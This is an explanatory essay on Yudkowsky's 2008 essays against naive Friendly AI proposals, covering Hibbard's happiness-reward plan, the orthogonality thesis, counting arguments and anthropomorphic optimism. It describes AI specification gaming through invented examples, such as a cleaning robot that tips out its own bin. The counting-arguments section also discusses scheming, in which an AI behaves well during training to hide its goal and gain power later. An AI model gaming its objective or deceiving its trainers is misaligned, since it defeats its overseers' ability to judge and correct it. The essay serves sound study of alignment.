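# The 2008 Essays Against Naive Proposals for Friendly AI, and How Their Objections Have Held Up

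## The essays and the proposals they answered

Friendly AI means a highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals would make its effects good for humanity. The American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the term, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he tried to describe the design that a benevolent machine would need. Many people who thought about the subject believed a short instruction would be enough, such as "make people happy", "reward the machine when people smile" or "bring it up kindly". Between November 2007 and January 2009, Yudkowsky published a series of essays arguing that such proposals fail, and that the people who make them miss the failure because they unknowingly fill gaps in the instruction with their own values.

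Machine learning researchers later adopted the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies a system's literal objective without producing the outcome its designers intended. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every piece of rubbish it picks up might tip out its own bin and pick the pieces up again.

The objections in Yudkowsky's essays deserve credit for anticipating that behaviour only where he identified the mechanism in advance, because a general prediction that things will go badly fits almost any failure. Some of his objections also concern machines far more capable than people, and experience with existing systems provides only indirect evidence for or against those.

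### Seven essays on a blog

When Yudkowsky wrote the essays, he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is also the co-author, with Nate Soares, of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote the essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed. In late 2008 the two debated there how quickly an AI might improve itself. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community site for much the same readers, and the essays moved there.

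He wrote for people with an interest in rationality, philosophy and technology, and he did not assume that they had trained a neural network. No journal reviewed the posts. Readers argued with them in the comments, and each post leaned on earlier ones, so that a phrase which looks like a throwaway joke in August 2008 often refers to a whole essay from July. Parables and thought experiments carry most of the argument. The essays that matter most for Friendly AI are these:

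- *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (November 2007): a genie can grant a wish safely only if it shares everything the wisher cares about.
- *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (June 2008): human minds fill a small corner of the set of possible minds, so few generalisations hold for all of them.
- *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (August 2008): people expect an optimising process to choose the solution that they would have chosen.
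- *Magical Categories* (August 2008): labelled examples do not hand a machine the full meaning of a word such as "happy" or "good".
- *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* (August 2008): "reward this and good things will follow" does not settle which outcome a powerful machine would bring about.
- *Dreams of Friendliness* (August 2008): a machine built only to answer questions raises many of the same difficulties as one built to act.
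- *Value is Fragile* (January 2009): leaving out one component of human values can remove most of a future's worth.

### Five terms from machine learning and decision theory

Supervised learning trains a program on examples that people have labelled. For a spam filter, users label thousands of messages as spam or not spam, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The labels give the right answers only for the training messages, so the program sorts new messages by whatever rule it formed during training.

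In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that has brought more reward, without being given the right answers. An owner who gives a dog a treat whenever it sits is training it this way. Rewards can arrive long after the action that earned them, so designers must also choose how much later rewards count. In the usual formula, a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one per cent of its value when γ is 0.9 and about 95 per cent when γ is 0.999, so a learner with the higher γ has more reason to plan ahead.

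A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that uses one tries to make that number as high as possible. For example, someone choosing a flat might give each one points for rent, daylight and distance from work, then take the flat with the highest total.

An optimiser is any process that searches for outcomes that score high on some criterion. A route planner, for example, compares thousands of routes and returns the quickest, even if it runs down a narrow street past a school, because its criterion doesn't include the school. Natural selection is also an optimiser, although no one designed it.

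A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. A call centre that wants satisfied customers may count the calls its staff close per hour, since satisfaction is hard to measure. Both may rise together for a while, until staff learn that they can close more calls by hanging up on customers, which leaves those customers less satisfied.

### Bill Hibbard's plan of 2001

Only one of the proposals that Yudkowsky attacked has a named author and a published text. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote about visualisation for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He devoted one instalment, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), to machines far more intelligent than people, which he expected within about a hundred years. Yudkowsky later stressed that the text had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Hibbard called it a column and a summary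 of a book draft. It reads like a column, covering topics from religion to the stock market in a few pages and giving the safety proposal a handful of paragraphs.

Hibbard came to his proposal by rejecting Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. He thought that any such law is ambiguous and needs judgement to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in the rules that governed it. This is recognisably a worry about specification gaming, although Yudkowsky would later hold Hibbard up as naive. Hibbard proposed to shape what the machine wants, with "unconditional love for all humans" as its basic emotion, so that it would have no motive to look for loopholes.

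In the first stage of the plan, fairly simple machines learn to tell happy people from unhappy ones by their "facial expressions, human voices and human body language". Engineers then "hard-wire the result of this learning as the innate emotional values" of more complex machines, which receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are not. The learned recogniser thus supplies the reward for a reinforcement learner, with expressions as the proxy for happiness. Hibbard added that the machines could also learn to predict future happiness and measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth, and take those predictions as values too.

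Hibbard modelled the machine's values on a mother's love for her children, in which she values each child and puts her effort where a child needs it. He did not propose to maximise smiles or average happiness. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since this might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people score 5 for happiness and a tenth scores −5, the average is 4, and it rises to 5 if the tenth person dies. He also wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest. It should not even want human company, because people might prefer to be alone. It could instead be rewarded when people wanted to be with it, and would then try to be attractive company without forcing itself on anyone. Yudkowsky's quotation in *Magical Categories* stops before all of these qualifications, so whether or not they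 would rescue the plan, a reader who knows only the quotation sees a cruder version than the one Hibbard published.

### The revision of 2004 and the quarrel of 2006

Three years later, Hibbard changed the first stage. He expected intelligent machines to change the world a great deal, which would put a recogniser frozen at one moment out of date. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) proposed two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The other learns how to behave, and is reinforced by human happiness as the first set recognises it.

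The paper also specified the values more closely. Long-term happiness should weigh heavily (a γ close to 1 in the formula above), so that the machine does not cause lasting unhappiness for the sake of immediate pleasure. Unhappiness should probably count for much more than happiness. To remove the incentive to kill unhappy people, the machine might go on counting people after they die, at the lowest possible score. If that score is −10 in the example of the ten people, the death of the unhappy one lowers the average from 4 to 3.5. Hibbard left the details to politics because he feared that, without a public process, powerful machines would hold the values of the organisations that built them, namely profit for companies and political and military power for governments.

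Yudkowsky's criticism reached Hibbard through a book. On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists a message titled *Two draft papers*, sharing drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. In one of them, which Oxford University Press published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether Hibbard's machine would end up filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

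Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky had conflated Hibbard's idea with an unrelated, failed neural network experiment, assumed an incompetent version of the idea, and ignored the 2004 revision. On 7 June he repudiated the statement that the recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired, and he asked Yudkowsky to quote the later paper instead.

Hibbard's retreat was narrow. He kept reinforcement learning as the basis of intelligence and long-term collective human happiness as the basic reward, and he was not sure that hard-wired recognition would inevitably end badly. He said he made the change because people may someday take other physical forms and a machine should still recognise them, and he conceded nothing about smiley faces. He also listed the features of the design that he wanted critics to attack, including recognition as accurate as any human's, a method of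 combining people's happiness that gives no motive to change the number of people, and a model of what makes each person happy in the long run.

Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two versions. He promised a footnote about the 2004 paper but kept the 2001 quotation because he thought nothing in the later paper would be as clear to an outside reader. Hibbard replied on 15 June that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column, though he saw no chance of that. The two men disagreed partly because they meant different things by reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky meant what such systems do in practice. Hibbard meant any process in which results strengthen the behaviour that produced them, including natural selection and scientific method. In *Reply to AIRisk*, his public summary of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning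 as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. The failure of one algorithm is weak evidence against a proposal that uses such a broad definition.

*Magical Categories* opened with Hibbard's 2001 passage on hard-wiring, two years after he had repudiated it. Near the end, Yudkowsky mentioned the 2004 revision and dismissed it in a few lines, but he did not say that Hibbard had withdrawn the passage. The omission is unfair to Hibbard, though it does not affect the argument, which should be judged as an objection to anyone who would teach a machine its values from labelled examples.

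### Proposals without named authors

The other proposals are harder to check because most of them are known largely from Yudkowsky's own descriptions. In the 2006 exchange, he explained that the editors of *Global Catastrophic Risks* had asked him to quote specific people. In most cases he felt unable to, because he had met the arguments in conversation or on email lists, and he did not think it right to hold a message written in half an hour to the standard of a journal article. He chose Hibbard because Hibbard had put the idea in print.

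Yudkowsky counted himself among the people who had gone wrong. He wrote that for some years he had made the mistake of judging a machine's "stupidity" by its distance from his own aims. He also could not think offhand of a positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard mathematics.

Each of the unsigned proposals has a reasonable idea behind it. People who would make happiness an AI's only goal can point out that almost everyone values it, and that a long tradition in ethics treats it as the one thing good in itself. Those who would raise an AI kindly reason from children, who learn much of their decency from how adults treat them. A machine that only answers questions appeals to anyone who wants people to keep making the decisions. Some expected that no special design would be needed, because a mind intelligent enough to be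 dangerous would also be intelligent enough to see what is right, and would act on it.

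## Minds in general: why an AI need not want what people want

People who expect an intelligent machine to see what is right and act on it are predicting the behavior of a kind of mind that nobody has encountered. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, posted on 25 June 2008, Yudkowsky argued that such predictions have very little basis, because the minds people know well are human, and human minds are unusually alike.

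### Two to the trillionth power

Human minds resemble one another because they share an evolved design. LessWrong's wiki entry *Mind design space* lists some things one can safely assume about a stranger, such as that they feel anger and sadness, can see and hear, and speak a language. Evolution also tends to preserve old parts that many others depend on, because almost any change to them does harm. Yudkowsky's example was ATP synthase, an enzyme that supplies cells with usable energy. It has hardly changed in two billion years, so people and petunias both rely on it. Two AIs need not share any such inheritance, and he suggested that they might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

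He pictured possible minds as a map on which all of humanity is a dot. The dot lies inside a larger region of minds that people might one day grow into, and that region lies inside a far larger one of minds in general. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman.

Yudkowsky's next premise concerns the number of possible minds. He considered only those that someone could specify in a trillion bits (0s or 1s) or fewer, which is about 125 gigabytes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so this limit allows roughly 2 to the trillionth power minds, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim about all of these minds, such as "any mind this clever will value friendship", has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has a certain property has as many chances to be true. He concluded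 that people should resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

The figure is an upper bound, since most strings of a trillion bits don't describe anything that would run, let alone a mind. The chances are also not independent, as they would be for rolls of a die. No mind will ever find the largest prime number, however many try, because there isn't one. Yudkowsky allowed for this by speaking only of logically consistent properties, but the exception matters. Someone who believes that reason leads every capable mind to the same morality thinks that a capable mind with a different morality is as impossible as one that finds the largest prime, and the size of the space gives that person no reason to think otherwise.

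### The program and the ghost

Earlier the same month, in *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky had addressed a common first reaction to Friendly AI, which is that a machine able to rewrite its own code would delete the constraints its makers put there. He asked where that decision would come from. The computer runs only the program, and it does not contain the servant people imagine, who reads the programmer's orders and decides whether they are sensible.

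One of Yudkowsky's illustrations was a student whose program printed a shopping bill before calculating the total, so it always printed zeroes. The student thought the computer should have put the steps in the right order, since it was obvious. A reader objected that some programming languages do work out the order themselves, but they can do this only because someone built in that ability, which was Yudkowsky's point. He did not mean that programmers must foresee every decision. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue found better moves than its programmers could have, but every move still followed from the code they wrote.

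People can now type a plain request to a language model and often get roughly what they meant, much as the student expected. The joke is dated, but the claim still holds, because training built the machinery that responds to the request. The claim also applies to specification gaming. If a cleaning robot's score leaves out the rubbish it tips from its own bin, no other part of the robot will make up for the omission.

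Yudkowsky extended the idea to persuasion in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, posted on 26 June. He imagines a mind that accepts an argument when a certain transistor outputs +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The grey man stands in for any mechanism that flips the signal, and such a mechanism would break no law of physics. So for any argument, some possible mind rejects it. This is a better argument than the one from the number of possible minds, because it explains how to build a mind that is the exception.

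Two minds can both obey the laws of probability and still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose they see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. If the first mind began by treating every proportion of red as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession, (red balls drawn + 1) ÷ (balls drawn + 2), gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball is red. Yudkowsky pointed out that the second mind could answer 2/7. It would do so, for instance, if it was certain that the barrel started with six balls of each colour and that nobody put any back, since two of the seven remaining balls would then be red. The two minds disagree because they made different assumptions before the first draw. A mind without assumptions, which Yudkowsky compared to a rock, could not settle the matter because it could not draw any conclusions.

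However, a mind built to reject correct arithmetic would be bad at arithmetic, and people who think that some arguments compel every rational mind don't count pocket calculators as rational minds. The important question for Friendly AI is whether a mind could reject human values and still be extremely good at everything else.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on one island. He called this claim the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not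 stay intelligent for long.

Many moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, find the thesis hard to accept. *Against Coercion* (2026) sets out the hopeful version of their view. If people discover moral truths as they discover mathematical ones, any rational agent might recognise those truths as binding, and an AI that did so would behave well voluntarily, whether or not its designers wanted it to.

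A reader who leaned towards realism similarly suggested, in a comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, that an AI could learn what people think is right and then work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would be running while it judged this, and where that code had come from. The reader answered that if anyone already knew, the AI would not be smarter than a human. That is a fair reply about the AI's conclusions, but it doesn't supply a standard for reaching them. Deep Blue's programmers could not have found its moves themselves, but they could state exactly what counts as winning at chess, and nobody has written down the equivalent for ethics. Yudkowsky had some sympathy with the reader's hope, and said he had held it himself in 1996.

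Bostrom replied to the realists partly by drawing on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them. To avoid depending on Hume, Bostrom added that even if moral beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a machine might become very intelligent without ever forming them.

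Bostrom also borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, but pointed out that the man could still plan flawlessly for the life he prefers. The thesis concerns skill at planning, so it can be true even if a fully rational agent would be good.

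Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. A superintelligence is supposed to surpass humans in virtually every field, which should include ethics, so one that makes paperclips should be able to ask whether they are worth making. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that it might well ask. But it would need a standard to compare its goal with another, and the only one it has is its present goal. It would therefore ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep the one it has.

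He gave one exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Häggström's answer works for a machine that judges everything by one definite goal. People, however, have many conflicting aims and sometimes revise one in light of another. Häggström attributed this to human confusion about what we want, but an AI trained on human writing might be confused in the same way. If so, his argument is much weaker for that AI.

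The realists have a better case if moral truths motivate everyone who grasps them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that this would rule out a large part of Bostrom's range of combinations, which seems right unless a machine could master every other subject and still fail to grasp morality. But as Häggström notes, the plan of relying on moral truth then works only if moral truths exist, a machine can find them, and finding them is enough to make it act.

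*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that the truths must also be good for humans when AIs apply them. An AI that followed Kant's ethics, for example, would refuse to lie to people or kill them, but it might not care whether they flourish.

### From possible to likely

Bostrom noted that his thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy any of them would be to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives it a similarly modest reading, on which great capability does not guarantee any particular final goal. This is enough to refute the idea that intelligence alone ensures good goals, but it doesn't show that an AI will probably have bad ones.

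In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares made the stronger prediction that AIs trained with something like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for supporting this with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. The map of possible minds cannot supply that evidence, because developers do not pick from it at random. They choose the training data and the reward, test the result and throw away what fails. In a discussion thread that MinibearRex (2012) opened for people rereading the 2008 essay, a reader called stcredzero asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that people could invent in the near future.

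A counting argument is an inference that we will probably get a certain kind of thing because there are more possible things of that kind. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares it to the creationist claim that proteins cannot have evolved because so few chains of amino acids do anything useful. The fraction may well be tiny, but natural selection does not assemble chains at random.

The best-known attack came from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticised a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith reasoned that a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme, whereas honest good behaviour requires fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope answered with a parody of this argument, based on a network that other researchers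 had trained to add numbers of up to four digits. The network saw 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions fail on the rest. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should have learned nothing useful beyond its examples, yet it also solved problems it had not seen.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced bad networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on others. Ordinary training passed close to these networks but ended at one that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples.

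Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat outcomes as equally likely without a reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses an old puzzle to illustrate the problem. If a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, how likely is a random line across the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole circle. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the line is chosen, and the same is true of questions about a random goal.

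An invented example shows how much it matters how a learner chooses among rules that fit its training examples. A depot wants a program that sends fragile parcels to a padded van. Each parcel may or may not be fragile, heavy or blue, which gives eight kinds of parcel and 2^8 = 256 possible sorting rules. The trainers show the program four parcels. The ordinary van gets a parcel with none of the three features and one that is heavy and blue, while the padded van gets one that is fragile and blue and one that is fragile and heavy. The examples don't cover the other four kinds, so 2^4 = 16 rules fit. A learner that picked one of these at random would pick the rule that sorts by fragility alone about 6 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the learner favours rules that use fewer features, with the weights below.

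| Rule that fits the examples | Number of rules | Weight of each | Chance of ending there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 1 | 100 | 81% |
| Heavy or blue, but not both | 1 | 10 | 8% |
| Rules that use all three features | 14 | 1 | 11% |

With thirty features there would be more than 2 to the billionth power rules, and a steep enough preference for simple ones could still put most of the probability on a few. But the most probable rule is not always the one the depot wanted. If both fragile parcels in the examples were blue and the other two were not, "fragile" and "blue" would fit the examples equally well, and each would have a 43 per cent chance.

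In comments replying to Belrose and Pope, Evan Hubinger and others defended a count that gives more weight to simpler possibilities. Such a count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add, and they thought it still puts most of the weight on goals that people would not want. A critic answered that the conclusion then depends entirely on the weighting rather than the counting, which seems right.

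A more worrying reply is that an AI that understood its situation could have almost any goal and still give the right answers throughout training, because doing so would serve that goal. Testing a faulty adder on new sums exposes the fault, but good results in training would reveal little about which goal such an AI had. This reply applies only to AIs already capable of long-term deception.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their parody does not support so low a figure, because refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is unlikely. They only sketched their further reasons, which concerned what neural networks learn easily. When questioned about *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author took a milder view, accepting that counting gives some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers train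 these systems.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, mentioned in the same comments, resembles the blue parcels. They trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. So a learner can settle on a wrong goal that nobody chose, and a small change to the data can sometimes prevent this. A forecast that powerful AIs will have bad goals depends on assumptions about which goals training favours and whether the AIs' designers would notice a wrong one in time.

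Recent critics of orthogonality often have this stronger forecast in mind. Yudkowsky has distinguished two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form is that such an agent need be no more complicated or awkward to build than its goal requires. Neither form implies that training is equally likely to produce every goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that paperclip scenarios are unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. In living things the two evolved together, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a good reason to doubt that developers will first build a neutral intelligence and then attach a goal to it. But it gives little reason to expect an AI's values to be human, since a spider's intelligence is just as closely tied to the spider's needs.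 Other critics argue that competition among AIs would eliminate pointless goals and favour those that make a machine more capable. If they are right, paperclips are an unlikely final goal, but a machine that valued its own growth above everything else might have no more use for people than one that valued paperclips.

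## Anthropomorphic optimism: expecting an optimiser to choose as we would

Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) describes one way that someone can know exactly what goal an AI has and still predict its behaviour badly. The person wonders how the AI might reach its goal, thinks of a plan that seems sensible, and predicts that the AI will choose it. This prediction is unreliable because the person judged the plan by their own standards rather than the AI's.

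In the Read the Sequences edition of the essay, Yudkowsky defines optimism as ranking the possible outcomes by your own preferences, picking one near the top, and ending up with that outcome as your prediction. This differs from ordinary anthropomorphism, which attributes human thoughts or feelings to things that lack them. Lara Foster, a commenter on the post, described moving a caterpillar in Central Park and watching it turn round and crawl to the tree it had been heading for. Words like "determined" came to mind, though she thought it was probably following a chemical from the tree. The error Yudkowsky describes doesn't require any belief about feelings. A programmer who knows that a route planner feels nothing may still expect it to avoid a narrow street past a school, because no other route came to mind.

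Anthropomorphic optimism resembles wishful thinking, and Yudkowsky thought his point applied to optimistic reasoning in general. But a wishful thinker believes something because they want it to be true, as when someone planning a picnic expects sunshine. A biologist who expects foxes to breed slowly may have nothing to gain if they do. The biologist's mistake starts before they form a belief, with the options they consider.

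Yudkowsky described the brain as a search process that produces solutions its owner will like. A tribe short of food could try hopping everywhere on one leg, but nobody proposes this, because a brain that considered every bad idea would never finish. Skipping such ideas works well when people plan for themselves, but when they predict what another optimiser will do, they may skip the ideas it would choose.

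### Five ways to reduce overdue books

Suppose a library has 400 overdue books and gives a program the goal of making that number as small as possible. The invented figures show what each plan would achieve.

| Plan | Overdue books after a year | Librarian's ranking | Program's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send readers a reminder | 250 | 1 | 4 |
| Let readers renew by phone | 300 | 2 | 5 |
| Double the fines | 200 | 3 | 3 |
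| Lend only to readers who have never been late | 60 | 4 | 2 |
| Stop lending books | 0 | 5 | 1 |

When a colleague asks what the program will do, the librarian thinks of reminders and checks whether they would serve the program's goal. They would, since they would reduce overdue books by 150. But this check only compares reminders with doing nothing, while the program compares them with the other plans, three of which do better. The librarian might never have listed the last plan, giving up lending, because people who run libraries don't consider it.

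A good forecast of what the program will do depends on the actions available to it and the way it searches, as well as how its criterion ranks the plans. If it can only send messages, reminders are the best plan it has. If it tries small changes one at a time, it may never reach the last plan.

Yudkowsky found that people rarely withdraw such a prediction when told that an AI may not think as they do. Instead, they look for a reason why the AI would agree with them anyway. The librarian might reply that a library without lending would lose its funding, and the council would then switch the program off. This could be true, but the librarian settled on reminders before thinking of this argument, and would probably have found another if it had failed.

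He suggested that evolution gave people this habit. On his account, people descend from those who could persuade the tribe that its interests required executing a hated rival, and sincere belief made them more persuasive. Two readers doubted that sincerity helped much. One, Michael Vassar, said research on deception shows that most people detect lies at about the rate of chance, which would leave honest believers with little advantage. The explanation is speculative, but the librarian's mistake doesn't depend on it.

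### The foxes that were supposed to hold back

Yudkowsky's main example came from biology, and he had described it at more length in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). Before 1966, he wrote, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and other biologists believed that predators would restrain their breeding to avoid eating all their prey. They relied on group selection, in which groups that survive or send out more colonists than others spread their members' genes. Yudkowsky illustrated the theory with foxes and rabbits, but admitted he had forgotten which species the real dispute concerned.

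Foxes that restrain their breeding leave rabbits for every fox, including those that breed freely and leave more cubs. Restraint can spread only if its benefits go mostly to other foxes that carry the gene for it. Yudkowsky gave the condition as C/B < F_ST, where C is the restrained fox's reproductive loss, B is its neighbours' gain, and F_ST measures how closely neighbours are related on average. If a fox loses one cub through restraint and saves four among its neighbours, C/B is 1/4, so the neighbours must on average be more closely related than half-siblings.

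He also described a simulation with groups of 25 animals. Altruism reduced an animal's fitness, roughly its expected number of surviving offspring, by 3 per cent, and groups made up entirely of altruists were twice as fit as entirely selfish ones. Newcomers from other groups replaced a fifth of the animals that died. Altruists and selfish animals both persisted. The altruists disappeared when the groups had 50 members, or when altruism reduced fitness by 6 per cent. Group selection for restraint was therefore possible, but only under narrow conditions.

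Selection among individuals can still lead animals to produce fewer young than they could. A bird may leave more surviving offspring by laying four large eggs than eight small ones, and selection will then favour the smaller clutch. The theory's critics denied only that animals would give up offspring for the good of the group.

### Wade's flour beetles

The biologist Michael Wade created group selection artificially in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), selecting populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* for larger or smaller numbers of adults every 37 days. In such experiments, the researcher counts each group and uses the largest or smallest to found the next generation of groups. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the populations selected for more adults averaged 178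 beetles and those selected for fewer averaged 20.

Yudkowsky reported that adult beetles in the small populations evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Someone who shared the early group selectionists' intuitions might have expected them to lay fewer eggs instead. Yudkowsky called the result obvious in retrospect. A beetle gets food by eating its neighbours' eggs, but laying fewer of its own only leaves it with fewer offspring.

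Yudkowsky was right that cannibalism played an important part, but his account differs from the scientific literature on who ate whom. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* cites papers from 1979 and 1980, by Wade and by McCauley and Wade, as showing that larvae eating eggs caused the change in population size. The habit was also not new. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* notes that biologists have known about egg cannibalism in these beetles for more than 80 years. Selection probably made an old habit more common, which is easier to predict than the appearance of a new one. The doubtful details matter to Yudkowsky's comparison with a tribe that eats its daughters, but not to his argument.

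He also left out the populations that Wade selected for large size. That selection succeeded even though it had to work against selection within groups, where a beetle can gain at its neighbours' expense. The same procedure thus produced crowded or sparse populations, depending on which groups Wade chose. A reader who knows only about the small populations might conclude that group selection always produces nasty results.

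Wade selected directly for groups with few adults, whereas the early theorists imagined that groups would survive better if they didn't exhaust their food. In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader argued that the beetles supported group selection, since cannibalism keeps numbers down as well as restraint does. Another replied that the original theory predicted traits that harm the individual and help the group. The first reader is right that the beetles show group selection working. The experiment counts against the early theorists only by showing that the means can be very different from the one they expected.

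Hens are an even better example of a criterion that goes wrong. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson, a leading advocate of group selection, describes how William Muir of Purdue University bred hens to lay more eggs. Muir first bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Egg production fell, because the hens that laid most did so partly by attacking their cage-mates. After six generations, his birds plucked and killed one another. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160 per cent in six generations.

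An individual hen's egg count was a poor proxy for what Muir wanted, although it looks like the obvious thing to measure. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports similar reversals when experimenters selected individuals. Selecting plants for large leaf area produced plants with smaller leaf area, and selecting beetles that emigrated more produced beetles that emigrated less. The experimenters chose the criterion themselves in these cases, yet it was a poor guide to the result, because each individual's score depended on how it affected its neighbours.

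### What became of group selection

Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* describes a "quiet comeback" for group selection among evolutionary theorists in recent decades. Wilson reports that a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, found that selection between groups worked in every laboratory experiment it covered, even where selection within groups opposed it. Wilson concedes that the review had almost no influence on most evolutionary biologists.

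The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker argued in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that group selection makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. According to lecture slides from the University of Utah, most biologists doubt that it is important in nature, although flour beetles responded to it more strongly than the models predict. Wilson's explanation is that the models assumed simple genes for selfishness or altruism, whereas interactions among real animals can make groups very different even when they start out much alike.

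Yudkowsky acknowledged the revival in 2007. His argument concerns how the early biologists reached their prediction, so it could be sound even if group selection turned out to be common. His claim to know how they reasoned is the weaker part. He held that they began with a beautiful picture of nature in balance and then looked for a mechanism to justify it, but neither of his essays quotes them. One reader pointed out that they might have started from the observation that elephants and lions have few young at a time. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby gave Yudkowsky's diagnosis some support when he commented on Pinker's essay that the cruder forms of group selection are "highly attractive to our evolved intuitions". But Tooby was a critic of those ideas, and their appeal today is only indirect evidence about what persuaded biologists before 1966.

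### Can a good idea have a bad origin?

Two days after *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky concluded in *Contaminated by Optimism* that people who notice their wishes led them to a forecast should discard it and start again by asking what the process in question would do. Adjusting the forecast is not enough, because the wish determined which possibility they considered in the first place.

A reader objected that people have to get their hypotheses from somewhere, and that the mistake is becoming attached to them. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2007, writing that an idea from a lunatic still deserves a fair calculation of the evidence. The two positions are compatible if there are many possible outcomes. A forecaster with only two outcomes to consider can weigh both, however they came up, but with a million, even a fair test of one favourite leaves nearly all the others unexamined,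 and the forecaster has no reason to think the favourite is among the likely ones.

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky said that members of a hungry tribe would agree to have one child per couple, and that the cruel alternative would not even occur to them. Another reader, J. Thomas, replied that people short of resources had often enslaved their neighbours and prevented them from having children, so Yudkowsky was himself being optimistic about human beings. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that the idea would not occur to his reader and had not occurred to the group selectionists. He added that anthropomorphism is often really a projection of life in rich countries. Thomas had the stronger argument, because a forecaster's own preferences are an unreliable guide to the choices of anyone with different preferences, including other people.

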